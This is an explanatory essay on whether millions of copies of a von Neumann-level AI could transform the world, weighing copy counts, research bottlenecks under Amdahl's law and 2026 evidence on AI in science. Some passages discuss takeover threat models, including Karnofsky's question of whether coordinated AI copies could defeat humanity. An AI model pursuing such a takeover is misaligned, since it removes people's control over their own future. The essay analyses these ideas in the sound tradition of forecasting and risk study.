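AI might transform the world without thinking any better than von Neumann did, if there were enough of it. In mid-2011, members of the forum LessWrong discussed *The Limits of Intelligence*, a Scientific American article in which the science writer Douglas Fox argued that physics may stop the human brain from becoming much more powerful. One commenter replied that even if no mind ever surpasses von Neumann's, "a few million of him" would be enough to change civilization.

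The commenter accepts Fox's ceiling for the sake of argument, so it doesn't matter how far intelligence can exceed von Neumann's or whether anyone can measure it. The argument depends on three premises: a machine can be about as able as he was, it can be copied cheaply, and more thinking of his kind would change the world a great deal.

The phrase "a million von Neumanns" has no clear origin. In *Modest Superintelligences* (2012), the computer engineer Wei Dai proposed making 100,000 clones of von Neumann, then ten billion copies in software. The closest early wording is "the million Von Neumanns", from a reply to the LessWrong post *The first super-intelligent AGI will be built by a team of 1m*. (AGI, artificial general intelligence, usually means AI that can do most intellectual work about as well as people.) The post mentions AutoGPT, a program released in March 2023, so it was written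 at least a decade after Dai's proposal.

### Quality, speed and number

In *Superintelligence* (2014), the philosopher Nick Bostrom described three ways machines could outdo people. A machine could think better than a person (quality) or do what a person does but much faster (speed), or many minds could together achieve far more than any existing group (number). Bostrom thought any one of these could eventually lead to the others, because a fast or large enough workforce could invent a better kind of mind.

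In a well-known example from his TED talk, Harris imagines an AI no smarter than an ordinary team of researchers at Stanford or MIT. Electronic circuits work about a million times faster than biochemical ones, so he reasons that the AI should think about a million times faster too. In one week it would do a million weeks of thinking, or about 19,200 years, which Harris rounds up to 20,000. By the same reckoning, a company six months ahead of its competitors would be 500,000 years ahead.

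The arithmetic is right, but a fast circuit doesn't guarantee fast thought. A computer may need an enormous number of steps to do what billions of neurons do at once. Dario Amodei, chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, expected powerful AI to work at roughly 10 to 100 times human speed. At that rate, a week would still give between ten weeks and two years of thought.

A million people working for a week also do about 20,000 years of work, but they can't always replace one person working a million times as fast. They can try a million approaches to a problem at once, but most of them have to wait if each step depends on the one before. A million copies of von Neumann would hardly have been quicker than one at checking the four cases in Halmos's lecture.

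The LessWrong post about a million von Neumanns argues that whoever builds the first AI at his level won't be able to take over the world, because everyone on Earth will already have thousands of weaker AIs, which will outnumber it 70 trillion to one. Someone replied that a chess grandmaster can easily beat ten mediocre players at once. Both could be right, since numbers help more in dividing up routine work than in choosing a chess move.

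### Where the copies would come from

Dai's clones would be the hardest way to get many von Neumanns. A clone would share his genes but not his tutors, his father's library or the chance events of his development. One commenter supposed that genes account for half of the variation in ability and that von Neumann was one in a billion, or about 6 standard deviations (SD) above average. Genes would then explain about 3 SD of his lead, and a typical clone with an average upbringing would have a level of ability that about one person in 740 reaches. Chance and upbringing would spread the clones around that level by about 0.7 SD, so only about one in 90,000, or perhaps one of Dai's 100,000 clones, would match von Neumann.

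A better upbringing would improve those odds, and Dai budgeted $10 million per clone for raising and educating them. That comes to $1 trillion, ten times the $100 billion total he gives. His total fits 10,000 clones, the number several early commenters mention, so he may have increased the number of clones later without changing the cost.

Software avoids the problem of upbringing, because a copy includes everything the original has learned. Dai's later stages use whole brain emulations, which are computer simulations of a particular person's brain. Nobody can emulate a human brain, and von Neumann's can no longer be scanned. But an ordinary AI model is also software. If a company could train a model to von Neumann's level, it could copy that model like any other file.

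In his 2022 Cold Takes blog essay *AI Could Defeat All Of Us Combined*, Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, estimated how many copies there might be. Training a model takes far more computing power than running it. Using a colleague's estimates of both amounts, he calculated that whoever trained the first human-level AI could use the same computing power to run several hundred million copies for a year each, equal to 5–10% of the world's working-age population. The copies could then earn money to rent more computers, or find ways to run more copies on the computers they had.

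Karnofsky assumed only that each copy could do roughly what a person working remotely can do, so his argument doesn't require any copy to be as capable as von Neumann. He asked whether AIs could defeat humanity if they all worked together against it, and left aside whether they would want to. His number depends on very uncertain estimates of how much computing power training would take, but even if it were a hundred times too high, there would still be millions of copies.

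Amodei sets a higher standard in his essay *Machines of Loving Grace* (2024). He describes an AI smarter than a Nobel Prize winner in most relevant fields, with millions of copies running on the computers used to train it, and calls the result a "country of geniuses in a datacenter". UNESCO counted the equivalent of about 8.9 million full-time researchers worldwide in 2018. A million AIs working ten times as fast as people would do slightly more work than all those researchers.

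The philosopher William MacAskill and Fin Moorhouse argue in *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) that AI able to speed up research could bring a century of technological progress in a few years. They worry that people would have little time to respond to new weapons and AI-enabled dictatorships, and to decide whether digital minds have moral standing. Their argument doesn't require any single AI to be a superintelligence, because a very large AI research workforce might be enough.

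In *From AGI to Superintelligence*, a chapter of *Situational Awareness* (2024), former OpenAI researcher Leopold Aschenbrenner argues that hundreds of millions of human-level AIs could do a decade's work on AI algorithms in a year or less, and that the systems they designed would be vastly more able than people. His conclusion is stronger than the LessWrong commenter's, and it needs the extra assumption that better algorithms lead to far better minds.

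### Copies share blind spots

A million copies of one mind would be less varied than a million different people. Daniel Kokotajlo, an AI forecaster who used to work at OpenAI, told Luisa Rodriguez in an interview that a handful of companies, each running a million copies of one to three of its best AIs, would amount to "basically 10 minds". He was worried about who would choose those minds' values, but copies would also tend to make the same mistakes.

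Suppose a proof contains a subtle error, and each of ten referees has an even chance of noticing it. If they judge independently, all ten will miss it about one time in a thousand. If they are copies that reason in exactly the same way, all ten will miss it half the time. The copies' agreement would look like strong confirmation but add almost nothing to one referee's opinion. Copies of von Neumann would all start with his weaknesses, such as topology.

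The copies needn't stay identical. Von Neumann picked up new fields quickly, so one copy could spend a few months learning chemical engineering while another studied accounting. A company could also train several models in different ways. Retraining would take time and money and might not change the deepest shared habits of thought, but the copies could still divide work much as people do.

Copies may also work together better because they are similar. Shulman, in *Whole Brain Emulation and the Evolution of Superorganisms*, argues that competition would favor groups of related emulations whose members were ready to sacrifice themselves for the group. A copy that expects a thousand others to continue its work has less reason to fight over credit or promotion. Dai makes a similar point about clones, who would share an upbringing and probably many of their goals.

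Shared goals might not be enough, though. People in groups sometimes leave a problem alone because each assumes someone else will deal with it, and a team of copies might do the same. So large numbers of AIs may need managing, much as large numbers of people do.

### Research has to wait for the world

Even perfectly organized copies would have to wait for experiments. A project might take ten months, with eight spent on thinking and two on an experiment that can't be sped up. If AI did the thinking ten times as fast, the project would take 2.8 months. Even if AI did the thinking a million times as fast, the project would still take at least two months, so it could never go more than five times faster overall.

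Programmers know this as Amdahl's law, after the computer scientist Gene Amdahl. If *f* is the share of the work that can't be sped up and the rest goes *s* times faster, the whole job goes 1 ÷ (*f* + (1 − *f*)/*s*) times faster. The overall speedup can't exceed 1 ÷ *f*, however large *s* becomes.

Amodei predicted that AI could fit 50 to 100 years of progress in biology into 5 to 10 years, a tenfold speed-up. By the formula, this is possible only if no more than a tenth of the work has to go at its old pace. Fitting a century into five years would be a twentyfold speed-up, and no more than 5% of the work could go at its old pace. Amodei expects a tenfold rather than a thousandfold speed-up partly because of slow experiments and other limits, which he discusses at length.

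But the share that can't be sped up can shrink, because researchers with more time to think can choose better experiments, replace some with simulations, or run several at once. Mathematics needs hardly any experiments, which may help explain why AI has advanced so fast there. A drug trial that measures whether patients survive for five years is at the other extreme. Even a fivefold speed-up would bring a century of progress in 20 years.

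In *Reflections on Intelligence* (2016), the philosopher Magnus Vinding objects more broadly that people's power to achieve their goals comes mostly from tools, knowledge and skills spread across the whole economy, so a very able mind can't get far ahead of everything it depends on. The Manhattan Project, which built the first atomic bombs, supports his view. Only about 4% of its money went to Los Alamos, where Bethe and von Neumann worked. Most of the rest paid for the plants that enriched uranium and produced plutonium. A million von Neumanns might have designed better plants, but workers would still have had to build them.

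Adding thinkers also brings diminishing returns. *Artificial general intelligence is here, and it's useless* expresses doubt that 70 billion people would be much better than 7 billion, and asks why artificial brains should be different. The economist Nicholas Bloom and colleagues found in *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?* (2020) that keeping up the steady doubling of the number of transistors on a chip took more than 18 times as many researchers as in the early 1970s.

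Shulman offered a way around both problems on the 80,000 Hours Podcast in 2024. He argued that AI could run robots as well as do research, and that the robots could build factories, power plants and more robots, so the tools would grow along with the number of minds using them. Total progress could then speed up even if each extra researcher added less than the last, as long as the workforce grew fast enough. Training eighteen times as many researchers took half a century, but a company with enough computers could add that many AI copies in a day. The robots and power plants would still have to be built first, so on Shulman's account Vinding's objection becomes one about when progress could speed up.

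### What one von Neumann achieved

Von Neumann's career shows a very able person trying to change what governments do. Ellenberg (2025), in *Americans to Celebrate*, credits him with shaping America's nuclear strategy. In 1953 and 1954 he chaired a committee that advised the Air Force on long-range missiles. It concluded that hydrogen bombs would soon be light enough for a missile to carry, and so destructive that the missile needn't be very accurate. He helped brief President Eisenhower in July 1955, and that September Eisenhower gave the missile program the highest national priority.

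According to Blair, von Neumann was arguing in 1950 for a preventive war against the Soviet Union, but he failed to bring it about. President Truman's government considered such a war that year and rejected it.

Von Neumann had a technical answer to a question the Air Force was already asking about missiles, and he had powerful allies there. A preventive war would have meant killing huge numbers of people because of a prediction, and the case against it didn't rest on a miscalculation that a cleverer man could have corrected. More copies of him would probably have changed little, except that they might all have recommended the same war. The Cold War ended without a nuclear exchange, so their unanimous advice would have been very dangerous.

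Von Neumann's career is weak evidence about what a million AIs could do. Nobody can know whether the missile program would have won its priority without him. He was also a single adviser with a few years to live, while a million AIs could write to every official, run companies or work for several governments at once. His career does show that even an outstandingly able adviser with access to a president can't be sure that other people will act on his advice.

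### AI in research in 2026

Scientists now use AI enough to show where the delays appear. In *AI in Science*, Codreanu, Imas and colleagues (2026) combined 15 million interactions with Google's Gemini models, a list of more than 2,600 specialized scientific models and a survey of 637 scientists in the United States and Britain. Those surveyed estimated that AI saved them nearly seven hours a week on average. For someone working 40 hours a week, that would mean doing 40 hours' work in about 33, a speed-up of about 1.2 times.

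About 41% of them also said that their backlog of untested hypotheses had grown, against about 25% who said it had shrunk. The bottleneck calculation predicts this, because hypotheses have become easier to produce but no faster to test. Hall, in *Why AI is speeding up scientific research but not lab experiments*, reports that AI helps less in the laboratory. The survey relies on scientists' own estimates, and many of its authors work for Google, which sells AI, but a company selling AI has no obvious reason to advertise a growing backlog.

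Scientists may not be using AI for the hardest parts of their work. Liao, Shan and Chatterji (2026), in *Science at the Frontier*, studied more than half a million messages from 1,819 academic scientists on a ChatGPT plan for researchers. Reading and writing made up over half of the average scientist's use. So a speed-up of 1.2 times applies to people using AI assistants, and a million von Neumanns working on their own could do much better.

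AI research is a better test of that possibility, because most of its experiments run on computers. Clark (2026) explains in *Automating AI Research* that AI systems already write much of the code and can work alone for longer and longer. He cites figures from METR, an organization that evaluates AI, showing that the tasks a model can complete about half the time grew from those that take a skilled person about 30 seconds in 2022 to those that take about 12 hours in early 2026.

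Open-ended research has been harder. AI as Normal Technology's *AI agents can't yet do open-ended AI research* describes two case studies in which AI agents, models that carry out tasks largely on their own, worked on the central questions of unpublished papers. The agents had six days and thousands of dollars of computing for each paper, and did all the engineering without help. The papers' human authors rejected both results. A million copies of such agents could do a great deal of engineering, but they wouldn't yet match a million von Neumanns, because he was known for his ideas as well as his speed.

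By Amdahl's law, if engineering were half of the work in AI research and AI made it almost instant, the research would go only about twice as fast. *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (2026) adds that the pace of progress also depends on how long each round of improvement takes, from one model to the better one it helps build. If a round takes four months, there can be only three in a year, however many copies work on them.
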